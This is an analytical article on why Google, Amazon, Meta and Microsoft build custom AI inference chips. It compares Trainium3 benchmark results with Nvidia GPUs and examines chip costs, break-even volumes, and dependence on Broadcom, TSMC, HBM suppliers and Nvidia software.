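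### Trainium3: 4% or 2.28 times?

Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to the AgentX benchmark on November 25. The test used GLM-5.2 and 5.3, which have 744 billion parameters, with 4-bit numbers and vLLM. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. It also reports a 4% lead but doesn't explain what the 4% measures.

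The two figures agree if 4% is the lead per chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 costs $1.05 an hour and a GB300 costs $2.31. A chip that produces 2.28 times as much per dollar at those prices produces

2.28 × 1.05 ÷ 2.31 = 1.04 times as much per hour.

The same calculation works for the other speeds Faisal reports. In the test, speed per user meant the speed that 90% of requests reached or exceeded.

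| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Performance per dollar, relative to GB300 | Implied output per chip, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Each Trainium3 chip thus did about as much work as a GB300, and its lower cost provided nearly all of the lead.

Equal output per chip is surprising because the GB300 has 1.6 times Trainium3's memory bandwidth, nearly twice its memory and six times its 4-bit arithmetic speed. In the simplified calculation above, which used a different model, a GB300 served about 60% more users than a Trainium3. SemiAnalysis credits the result to how Amazon spreads a model's experts over many chips, and Chen and colleagues also found that Trainium3 uses its memory bandwidth more fully. It may also be that engineers had not yet tuned the GB300 as thoroughly for this model.

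### Time to first token

Nvidia's GB300 started answering sooner than Trainium3. At peak performance, EconoTimes reports, 90% of requests received their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Trainium3 needs improvement on this measure.

This delay can matter more than writing speed because agents' answers are often short. At 250 tokens a second, writing 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds. If the first token takes 4.5 seconds, the whole request takes 6.3 seconds. A GB300 that writes at the same speed but starts after 1.8 seconds would finish in 3.6. Most requests start sooner than this on both systems, and Chen and colleagues describe Trainium3 as very competitive on total response time.

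An operator can account for such delays by measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every response-time target. If the target were a first token within two seconds, the GB300 setup would meet it for at least 90% of requests, but the Trainium3 setup would not. Amazon could respond faster by lowering the load on each chip, but it would lose some of its cost advantage.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, has the same problem under heavy load. In the MLPerf Endpoints test, its 90th-percentile delay before the first token rose from 0.2 seconds with five simultaneous requests to 9.2 seconds with 1,536.

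### What could change the results

SemiAnalysis called the Trainium3 results an "official preview" that may change as it continues to check them. Its cost figures are estimates of what a hyperscaler pays to own the chips in large numbers. They are useful for Amazon when it decides which chips to install, but an AWS customer pays rent that includes Amazon's profit. If a Trainium3 cost 50% more than estimated, the largest lead would shrink from 2.28 times to about 1.5 times.

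Software tuning can make a bigger difference than that. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company used Maxwell, its code-optimization system, to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 at three times vLLM's peak throughput on AgentX on the same hardware, beating every comparable published GB300 setup. This is a vendor's claim about a different model, but if Nvidia found a similar gain for GLM on the GB300, Trainium3's lead would disappear.

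Engineers from the chip companies also help with the tests. Quilici and colleagues thank large teams at Nvidia and AMD, and Amazon and Google worked on their own submissions. Expert help makes the results a fairer guide to what each chip can do, if every company puts in a similar effort, but a customer without such experts may get less performance. SemiAnalysis reduces this problem by relying mainly on the public versions and recommended settings of vLLM and SGLang, and it checks the accuracy of every result.

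Equipment around the chips, such as storage, can also affect performance. Nexithon describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius on a server with eight B300s. When the server could keep KV caches on shared flash storage, it produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour as when it used only HBM. The share of successful requests that started within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the flash storage, the server spent 60% of its prefill work recomputing text it had already processed.

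The November comparison's largest omission was Vera Rubin. Faisal notes that in Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Chen and colleagues also say that Trainium3 beats every other accelerator "besides Vera Rubin" over the whole curve. Trainium3 therefore outperformed the systems that most Nvidia customers already had, but not Vera Rubin, which they could order next.

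Nvidia advertises a much larger improvement over the GB300. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports 30 times the throughput per megawatt and a 35-fold reduction in cost per token, both measured by Nvidia. The throughput figure is for DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. The GB300 may be near its limit at that speed, which would make the ratio unusually large. Multiplying Vera Rubin's 3.3-fold lead over Trainium3 by Trainium3's roughly twofold lead over the GB300 gives about sevenfold, which is probably a better guide for GLM.

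### No public test of MTIA or Maia

None of the main public tests appears to include Meta's or Microsoft's chips. By late November, AgentX covered Ironwood, Trainium3, Nvidia and AMD GPUs and OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño. Chips from Huawei and Alibaba were due to follow. SemiAnalysis thanks Meta and Microsoft for supporting InferenceX but lists no results for MTIA or Maia.

Other tests don't fill the gap. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt, which would suit hyperscalers short of power, but the test requires access to the hardware. Nvidia (2026) has published Vera Rubin's results in MLPerf Endpoints, which companies can use to present their own systems. Meta doesn't sell or rent its chips,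 so outsiders can't test them unless Meta cooperates.

The remaining data comes from the companies themselves. At Hot Chips in August, Meta said the MTIA 300 matches GPUs at a competitive cost and speeds up parts of recommendation training by more than 1.8 times, ServeTheHome reports. Meta compared the MTIA 400 with the MTIA 200, which has less than a fifteenth of its 16-bit arithmetic speed and a forty-sixth of its memory bandwidth. The 44% saving that Meta measured on the MTIA 200 is much stronger evidence, but it applies to recommendation models.

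On paper, the MTIA 400 is in the same class as the GB300, and the MTIA 450 falls a little short of Vera Rubin. A finer ranking isn't possible, because the Trainium3 test shows that a chip can match another that has 1.6 times its bandwidth. The Ironwood and Trainium3 results also depended mostly on cost, which Meta hasn't disclosed for any of its new chips.

The MTIA 400 has 15% more memory bandwidth than the GB300. If that gave it 15% more output, it would still have to cost no more than about $1.17 an hour to match Trainium3's best result per dollar, based on SemiAnalysis' estimates.

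Meta made Muse Spark Open, one of the four models in the Ironwood tests. Shan and colleagues say the model's designers adapted it to GPUs, and its public AgentX results include Google's chip but not Meta's.

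## Why four companies designed their own inference chips

In the tests of Ironwood and Trainium3, the custom chips' advantage came mostly from their lower cost. Nvidia's profit probably accounts for much of the difference in cost. In the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier. At that margin, Nvidia spends about $25 in direct costs to make and supply equipment that it sells for $100.

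Hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia's company-wide gross margin applies to those sales, about $45 billion was gross profit. The hyperscale category may include companies other than these four, but the figures give an idea of how much money is at stake.

A company that designs its own chip can't save all of this. It still pays TSMC, the memory makers and usually a design partner, all of which make a profit. It also has to pay its own engineers. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, only 8% of its revenue. A hyperscaler spreads its design costs over far fewer chips.

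### A growing bill for familiar work

A company trains a model once or a few times, but it pays for inference with every request. In October, Amazon's Andy Jassy said that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). The number of tokens on Bedrock, AWS's model service, grew almost 17-fold in a year. Revenue share doesn't show how much inference costs AWS, but growth this fast makes even a small saving per token valuable. Microsoft says the main purpose of its Maia 200 chip is to improve the economics of token generation.

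Hyperscalers also know this work well enough to design for it. Meta says MTIA is more cost-efficient than general-purpose chips because it suits Meta's own workloads. Microsoft simulated the calculations and communication of language models before it had a physical chip, and used the results to design the chip, network and software together.

The best evidence for this argument is the 44% saving Meta measured on the MTIA 200. But Meta had years of experience with the recommendation models that chip runs, and language models may be harder to predict.

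### Power, supply and leverage

If a data center can get only 100 megawatts, a chip that produces 20% more tokens per watt lets its owner serve about 20% more users without a new building. Google's Vahdat calls power a binding constraint, and 信報財經新聞's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke* reports that Meta's Yee Jiun Song expects the new MTIA chips to outperform Nvidia's processors per watt and per dollar.

Power is in short supply. Jassy writes in Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 and still had customers it couldn't serve. The evidence that custom chips ease the shortage is weaker. The MTIA 200 did about as much work per watt as the GPUs it replaced, and Microsoft's claim of a 1.7-fold advantage for the Maia 200 covers only services that Microsoft chose.

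Scarce GPUs are another reason to have a second source of chips. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said in July that Amazon would not have enough computing capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. That capacity also depends on buildings, electricity and memory, so GPUs are only part of the problem. Custom chips run short too. Customers had reserved nearly all of Amazon's Trainium3 capacity within months of its release, and all of Google's TPUs.

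Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gives bargaining power as a reason, saying that custom silicon will provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage" (quoted in Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*). A company that can credibly buy fewer GPUs can ask for a lower price on the rest. For example, a 5% discount on 500,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would save $750 million.

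For this to work, Meta has to remain a large customer of Nvidia and AMD, and it intends to. The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) describes the Iris chip as a supplement to the two suppliers' processors. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the suppliers agreed in October to buy $4 billion of Meta's shares as part of larger chip deals. These terms could reflect Meta's leverage, but its size alone might have been enough to get them.

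Nvidia's accounts don't yet show much pressure on prices. Its margin rose over the past year, although discounts for a few customers might not be visible in a company-wide figure. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, but higher costs could explain the drop as easily as lower prices.

### When a chip pays for itself

The following example is illustrative and doesn't use any company's actual costs. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on designing a chip. Each chip costs $20,000 over its life and replaces a GPU that would have cost $30,000 and done the same work. The company saves $10,000 per chip, so it breaks even at

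design cost ÷ saving per chip = $1 billion ÷ $10,000 = 100,000 chips.

| Scenario | Cost to recover | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful design | $1 billion | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| New design every six months for two years | $4 billion | $10,000 | 400,000 |
| Same, but the last three designs cost half as much | $2.5 billion | $10,000 | 250,000 |
| One failed chip, then a successful one | $2 billion | $10,000 | 200,000 |
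| GPUs become 20% cheaper | $1 billion | $4,000 | 250,000 |
| One failed chip and 20% cheaper GPUs | $2 billion | $4,000 | 500,000 |
| GPUs become a third cheaper | $1 billion | None | Never breaks even |

Meta plans a new design every six months. Over two years, that costs four times as much as a single design unless engineers can reuse earlier work. Meta says its modular designs minimize the resources each generation needs, but it hasn't said how much they save. In the example, halving the cost of the three later designs would save $1.5 billion.

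GPU prices have an especially large effect because they change the saving on every chip. A 20% price cut reduces the saving by 60%. If its costs stayed the same, Nvidia could cut prices by 30% and still have a gross margin of 64%. The company in the example would then lose most of the benefit of its own chip, but it would pay less for every GPU it still bought.

A faster GPU has the same effect as a cheaper one. If a new $30,000 GPU did 50% more work, the custom chip would save nothing. This has partly happened with Trainium3, which beat the GB300 on performance per dollar but trails the newer Vera Rubin by a wide margin in Nvidia's own results. Amazon can keep using its installed Trainium3s, but it has less reason to make more.

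If the company spends the $1 billion two years before the chip enters service and needs a 10% annual return, it has to recover $1.21 billion, which takes 121,000 chips.

The $10,000 saving may be low for a good chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 costs $1.26 an hour less than a GB300, or about $11,000 less a year, and the two chips did about the same amount of work in the November test.

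The four companies are large enough to reach most of these volumes. Meta's one-gigawatt commitment is enough for up to 830,000 MTIA 400s, and AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips by December 2025. Jassy says AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which works out to 100,000 in 16 days, though this includes Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft's position is less certain. The lowest reported figure for its 2027 plans, 300,000 chips, would cover the cost of one successful design, but not if Microsoft also had to cover a failed chip and GPUs became cheaper.

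### How much the companies could save

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. Duprey notes that this isn't guidance from Meta, and that the bank assumes Meta adds five to six gigawatts of its own capacity for about $200 billion, chips make up 60% of the cost, and MTIA chips are about 40% cheaper than the alternatives.

Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions together produces the $8.5 billion, but it doesn't:

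$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion.

Meta would save $48 billion if it used MTIA for all of the new capacity. The bank's figure of $8.5 billion is about 18% of that, so the bank probably assumed that MTIA would replace about 18% of the chips Meta would otherwise buy. Eighteen percent of five to six gigawatts is 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts, very close to the amount Song says Meta has committed to deploying, though the bank may have used another method.

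On this reading, Meta would replace about $21 billion of purchased chips. The estimated saving depends heavily on what "40% cheaper" means. If it refers to the price of a chip, and an MTIA chip does only 80% as much work as the one it replaces, the saving is 25%, or about $5.3 billion. If MTIA is only 20% cheaper for the same work, the saving is $4.3 billion. Delays would also reduce the saving, because the MTIA 500 isn't due in data centers until the end of 2027. The 40% is close to the 44% that Meta measured on the MTIA 200, but that chip didn't use expensive HBM, and the new ones do.

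Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, is more optimistic. According to Duprey, Tan claims that custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost. Broadcom helps design such chips, so Tan has a financial interest in the comparison.

Amazon's estimate is larger. Jassy writes that Trainium will eventually save "tens of billions" of dollars a year in capital expenditure (spending on equipment and buildings). AWS plans to deploy two million more Trainium chips over the next two years, so at a million a year it would have to save $20,000 per chip to reach $20 billion a year. That is plausible if the gap of $11,000 a year between Trainium3 and the GB300 lasts for most of a chip's life, but much less so if the right comparison is with Vera Rubin.

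Jassy also expects Trainium to add several hundred basis points to AWS's operating margin, compared with using other companies' chips for inference. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 300 would mean $3 more operating profit on every $100 of revenue.

Amazon needs cash. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍) reports that the company's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon says its chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter. That figure includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor, and depends on what Amazon assumes those customers would otherwise have rented.

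Jassy's figures for performance per dollar need similar caution. He says Trainium2 was about 30% better than comparable GPUs and Trainium3 is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. Together, these figures imply that Trainium3 is 69% to 82% better than the older GPUs that Amazon compared with Trainium2. They don't show how it compares with newer GPUs.

### Four separate decisions, but not independent ones

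Tom's Hardware writes that Google, AWS, Microsoft and Meta "all independently reached the same conclusion" about inference chips. Their programs did start at different times and for different reasons.

| Company | First AI chip | Original workload | Move to generative inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, more than a decade ago | Voice recognition and translation | Ironwood in 2025, TPU 8i in 2026 |
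| Amazon | Inferentia, 2019 | Speech and image recognition | Trainium2 served most Bedrock tokens by late 2025 |
| Meta | MTIA 100, 2023 | Recommendations | MTIA 450 and 500, due in 2027 |
| Microsoft | Maia 100, 2023 | Copilot and OpenAI's models | Maia 200 in 2026 |

Each company's first chip reflected its business at the time. Google and Amazon both began with inference on fairly small models, long before chatbots became popular. Meta and Microsoft both presented their first chips after the boom in language models had begun, but Meta needed its chip to rank posts and ads, while Microsoft designed its chip for language models.

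The moves to generative inference came much closer together, with Google, Microsoft and Meta all announcing chips for it between April 2025 and April 2026. Shared pressures best explain this timing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months, so all four companies could see demand rising at the same time. They also faced the same dominant supplier and the same slow growth in memory bandwidth.

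Imitation of rivals' announcements is a weaker explanation, at least for Microsoft, which must have started work on the Maia 200 before Google announced Ironwood. Microsoft originally planned to mass-produce the chip in 2025, and a chip takes about two years to go from design to production. Meta could have taken Ironwood into account in the MTIA 450 and 500, but it had already been working on its own chips for years.

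Google's example probably did influence the others more generally. By the time Meta and Microsoft presented their first chips, Google had used TPUs for years, which showed that a hyperscaler could design a successful AI chip. AWS later hired the person who had led Google's work on running PyTorch on TPUs. Xie and colleagues recall that SemiAnalysis nicknamed Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's low-priced store brand.

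Amazon had already replaced part of a dominant supplier's business with its own chips. It introduced its Graviton processor in 2018, when nearly all its cloud customers used Intel processors. Jassy, who compares Trainium with Graviton, says Graviton offers up to 40% better performance for the price, and that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of AWS's main computing service now use it. Replacing Intel chips was easier in one respect, because no software platform tied customers to Intel as firmly as CUDA ties them to Nvidia.

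Suppliers are another link between the programs. Tom's Hardware itself points out that Broadcom works on both Google's TPUs and Meta's MTIA chips.

All four companies decided they needed their own chips for inference, but they disagree about how specialized those chips should be. Google now makes separate chips for training and inference, while Amazon uses Trainium for both.

The four companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. Because they share assumptions, all four could be wrong if, for example, Nvidia cuts its prices sharply or a new kind of model makes memory bandwidth less important.

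### Lower costs or a new business

Meta gains from MTIA mainly by spending less on its own services. It has no outside customers for the chips, so it bears the full cost of designing them, but it can decide for itself which models to move to MTIA and when.

In July, Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring a business that would rent out computing power (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the plans were still in development and could change. Even if Meta goes ahead, it may not rent out MTIA chips. Outside customers can already run their software on GPUs, so Meta could use MTIA for its own services and rent out the GPUs this frees up.

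For Amazon, chips are also a source of revenue. Its chip business is growing by more than 100% a year, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). Earlier in the year, Jassy wrote that the business's annual run rate, then more than $20 billion, would be about $50 billion if it sold its chips to AWS and others, as other chip companies do. The $50 billion estimate includes Graviton and Nitro, and depends on the prices Amazon would charge itself.

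The savings from Trainium let Amazon charge customers less than the price of renting a GPU and still make more profit, but it can't force them to switch. Jassy says some will always choose Nvidia, so Amazon has to keep buying GPUs even if Trainium is cheaper to run. Meta, by contrast, can choose the chips for its services on cost and performance alone.

Google has the same two motives as Amazon. Microsoft runs a large cloud but, like Meta, uses its chips mostly for its own products, so lower operating costs are the main benefit for now.

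### The case against custom chips

Models may change before a chip recovers its cost. Meta considers the two years between design and production a risk, and the chip must then stay useful for its working life, which Jassy puts at five to six years. A chip that Meta starts designing in 2026 might therefore have to run models from 2033 or 2034.

Meta's answer is to introduce a new chip about every six months. This approach is promising but unproven, since Meta has yet to deploy the MTIA 400, 450 or 500 widely. It also helps only with future purchases, not with chips already installed.

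A flexible chip can still be useful for some work after it becomes outdated for its original task. Meta says the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 will be able to handle all its workloads, so it could move an outdated chip from language models to recommendations. Amazon moved Trainium2 from training to inference.

Low volume is a greater risk for specialized chips because splitting one design into two leaves each version with fewer units to cover its cost. Google and Amazon can make up some of the volume by selling or renting chips to others. Meta relies on its own demand and on reusing parts of its designs. It says the benefits of highly optimized chips can offset their development cost, but it hasn't published the figures.

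Software is harder to account for because the spending continues after the design is finished. If the company in the break-even example spent $200 million a year on software for five years, it would have to recover $2 billion in total, which takes 200,000 chips. Releasing a chip every six months adds to the software spending, because if each one stays in service for five years, Meta could eventually have ten generations running at once.

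Meta says its software gives engineers the same programming experience on every MTIA generation, and the company increasingly uses AI to write kernels. Google and Amazon have also made their chips work more directly with PyTorch. These measures reduce the work of moving a model but don't eliminate it. Spending eight months on one model, as Meta did with the MTIA 200, makes sense if the model runs on thousands of chips but not if it runs on a few dozen, so many smaller and newer models are likely to stay on GPUs.

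A company can also get some of the benefits without designing a chip, as Meta would with the reduced-memory AMD GPU that Shilov describes. AMD would do most of the design work and could spread much of the cost over the standard version. Meta would still pay AMD's profit margin but avoid the risk of another failed design.

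## Where the companies still depend on Nvidia and shared suppliers

Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips provided about four fifths of its AI computing power at the end of 2025. Amazon's provided at most about half, and Meta's and Microsoft's only a small part. Epoch estimates who owns the chips from financial reports, analysts' figures and news reports, and measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 running at 8-bit precision.

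The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with totals for the other three companies that longform.social attributes to Epoch. The last column gives each company's estimated share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue, from Epoch AI's notes on its methods.

| | AI computing power, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Own chips | Purchased chips | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue |
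|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | TPUs, almost 4 million | Nvidia, about 1 million | 9% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | Maia, not counted | Mostly Nvidia, some AMD | 21% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | Trainium, up to half | Nvidia, at least half | 9% |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | MTIA, not counted | Nvidia and AMD | 13% |

The figure for Amazon is the least certain. longform.social says AMD chips and Trainium each provide about half of Amazon's computing, but Epoch AI says Nvidia supplied the majority at every hyperscaler except Google, so "AMD" is almost certainly a mistake for Nvidia. Epoch AI also says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is least confident about Trainium. A million Trainium2s provide about as much computing as 650,000 H100s, so Amazon would have needed nearly two million Trainium2s to supply half of its computing. AWS said only that it had deployed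 more than a million Trainium chips by December 2025.

Epoch leaves out MTIA and Maia because Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Including them would change little. An MTIA 200 has less than a fifth of an H100's 8-bit performance, so even 900,000 of them would add less than 180,000 H100-equivalents to Meta's total.

The unit measures arithmetic, which often isn't what limits inference, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent out much of their computing, so what they own doesn't show how much they use themselves.

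### A smaller share can still mean more purchases

New AI computing capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A company whose new capacity grew at that rate could cut Nvidia's share of it from 80% to 40% in one year and still buy 25% more computing power from Nvidia than the year before.

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, up from $51.2 billion a year earlier. The table below shows the breakdown by type of customer, as given by secwatch.observer. The 2025 figures in the first two rows are calculated from the growth rates, on the assumption that Nvidia hasn't changed its categories.

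| Nvidia's data center customers | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | About $35 billion | $60.1 billion | About 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and other businesses | About $16 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| All | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% |

Hyperscale customers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell from about 69% to 56% because Nvidia's other customers increased their spending faster. Hyperscale customers still spent about $25 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier.

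Some of those other customers buy GPUs that the hyperscalers end up using. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has signed a deal to rent computing power from CoreWeave, a cloud company that runs Nvidia chips, and that Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again. The hyperscale figure therefore understates how much Nvidia hardware the four companies use.

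Forecasts for the wider market follow the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% and projects that custom chips will be in 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026. It also reports forecasts that custom chip shipments will grow 44.6% in 2026 and GPU shipments 16.1%. If server shipments grow at the same rates, then for every 100 AI servers shipped in 2025, the number with GPUs would rise from about 76 to 89 and the number with custom chips from about 24 to 34.

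### Why Google and Amazon keep buying GPUs

AWS plans to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, Haranas reports. At the GB300's rating of 1,400 watts, the chips alone would use 2.8 gigawatts. Epoch estimates that a data center uses about twice as much power as its chips are rated for, which would bring the total to about 5.6 gigawatts. AWS added a total of 3.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

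AWS chief executive Matt Garman says that AWS has built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Microsoft bought more than twice as much from Nvidia as Amazon did in 2025. Garman presents the size of the fleet as a selling point because many AWS customers want Nvidia chips.

Google has the same reason to buy Nvidia chips. Epoch thinks neither company is likely to cut back sharply on them, since they are still the most popular choice among cloud customers and either company would lose market share if it ran short. One analyst Epoch cites claims that Google has also had to buy many GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs.

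In 2025, Google probably paid Nvidia more than it paid for the TPUs that provide most of its computing. At nine percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Google's purchases came to about $18 billion, while Epoch estimates that it spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and the TPU figure covers only chips.

TPU output has risen quickly since then. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, which ended on August 2, 2026, with 65% more chips and twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. By that estimate, Broadcom shipped half as much TPU computing power in three months as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028, according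 to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026).

Google will sell some of its TPUs to other companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs too, and that Anthropic's filing to go public showed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. These sales make other companies less reliant on Nvidia, but they don't reduce Google's own reliance on it.

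### What Broadcom does

A custom chip replaces a purchase from Nvidia with purchases from several other companies. For the TPU and MTIA, the most important is Broadcom. The work is divided roughly as follows, though the details vary from chip to chip:

- Google's or Meta's engineers decide what the chip should compute and how its main parts should work together.
- Broadcom helps turn this into a physical layout of transistors and wires. It also supplies finished blocks of circuitry, such as the ones that send data off the chip at high speed.
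- TSMC manufactures the chiplets and packages them with the HBM.
- Broadcom delivers the chips and charges for its part of the work.

On April 14, 2026, Meta (2026) announced an expanded agreement with Broadcom, which will help with chip design, packaging and networking for several generations of MTIA planned through 2029. Meta committed to more than one gigawatt of chips at first, with "multiple gigawatts" to follow. The designs will use XPU, Broadcom's platform for building custom accelerators, and Broadcom's Ethernet equipment will connect the clusters.

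Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) describes Meta's agreement with Broadcom, which helps build its chips, as worth several billion dollars. Hock Tan, who heads Broadcom, agreed to leave Meta's board because of the deal's size but stayed on as an adviser on Meta's chip roadmap.

Replacing Broadcom would be slow because a new partner would have to supply its own versions of the blocks Broadcom provides. Google has started to reduce the risk of relying on Broadcom by working with the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek. An industry expert quoted in Third Bridge's *Google* calls this diversification rather than a replacement, and says Google wants to pay less of the "hefty tax" of Broadcom's margin on the complete package.

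Industry reports name Marvell, an American chip company, and Taiwan's Alchip as Amazon's partners on Trainium, and Marvell and Taiwan's Global Unichip as Microsoft's partners on Maia. Amazon's own Annapurna Labs does much of the design work on its chips. Google, Meta and OpenAI all work with Broadcom, although Quartz (2026) writes that each company has picked a different partner. If Broadcom had a serious design problem or ran short of engineers, several of the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips could be late at the same time.

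### TSMC and the makers of HBM

TSMC makes the chips for all four hyperscalers and for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing. Much of that capacity is in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a conflict there would affect both GPUs and custom chips.

In 2025, however, the main bottlenecks came after TSMC had manufactured the processors. Most large accelerators need a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which puts chiplets and HBM side by side on a thin layer of wiring. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing capacity. Phones and other products used the rest of that manufacturing capacity. TSMC could have made many more AI processors by taking capacity from those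 products, but couldn't have packaged them.

TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion in 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities.

The order of these steps also limits how fast a company can react to a shortage. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks later. If TSMC started making Meta's Iris chip on September 1, the first ones would ship in late December.

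Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November. In September, Tan told analysts that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" than it was forecasting, but he wasn't sure customers could install the chips in time. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that the forecast also accounted for unpredictable supply shortages.

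Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Its forecasts imply direct costs of about $37 billion in the current quarter, so the commitments equal more than ten quarters of costs at that rate. They probably cover many kinds of parts, but smaller buyers have to compete for the supply Nvidia hasn't reserved.

Custom chips do little to relieve the HBM shortage. An MTIA 450 and a Rubin GPU each have 288 GB of HBM, so replacing the Rubin with the MTIA 450 saves memory only if the MTIA chip does more work. An MTIA 500 will need even more memory.

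Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, which can also reduce the savings from a custom chip. In the previous section's example, a $20,000 custom chip replaces a $30,000 GPU. If each contains $5,000 of HBM and HBM becomes 50% more expensive, the custom chip costs $22,500. The saving is still $10,000 if Nvidia raises its price by the same amount, but it drops to $7,500 if Nvidia keeps its price at $30,000 and accepts a lower margin.

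### How far software lets work move

Researchers mostly develop new methods on Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts 15,327 mentions in research papers of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and 9,823 of the newer H100 and H200. The most-cited chip from a startup, Groq's, had 264. When researchers publish code for a new attention method, it usually runs on Nvidia hardware first, and somebody has to adapt it for other chips.

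PyTorch, vLLM and Triton reduce this work by different amounts.

| Part of the software | Does it move to another chip? | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model written in PyTorch | Usually | Supplying any operators the new chip lacks |
| Serving with vLLM | Yes, with a plugin for that chip | Keeping the plugin up to date with vLLM |
| Kernels written in Triton | Often | Retuning for speed and fixing hidden assumptions |
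| Kernels written in CUDA | No | Rewriting them |
| Division of a model across many chips | Partly | Adapting it to the new network and memory sizes |

The common tools are good at getting a model to run correctly but less good at making it run fast, because speed depends on details they hide, such as the size of a chip's local memory. The most complex Triton kernels that Meta moved to the MTIA 2i therefore needed new optimizations.

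Whether a model is worth moving off GPUs depends on how many chips it uses. Suppose the move takes $5 million of engineering work and then saves $11,000 per chip per year, about the estimated difference in cost between a Trainium3 and a GB300. The company recovers its money in about five weeks if the model uses 5,000 chips, but needs about nine years if it uses 50, and by then it will have replaced both the model and the chips. A company can therefore move most of its computing to custom chips by moving the few models that use the most chips, while keeping most of its models on GPUs.

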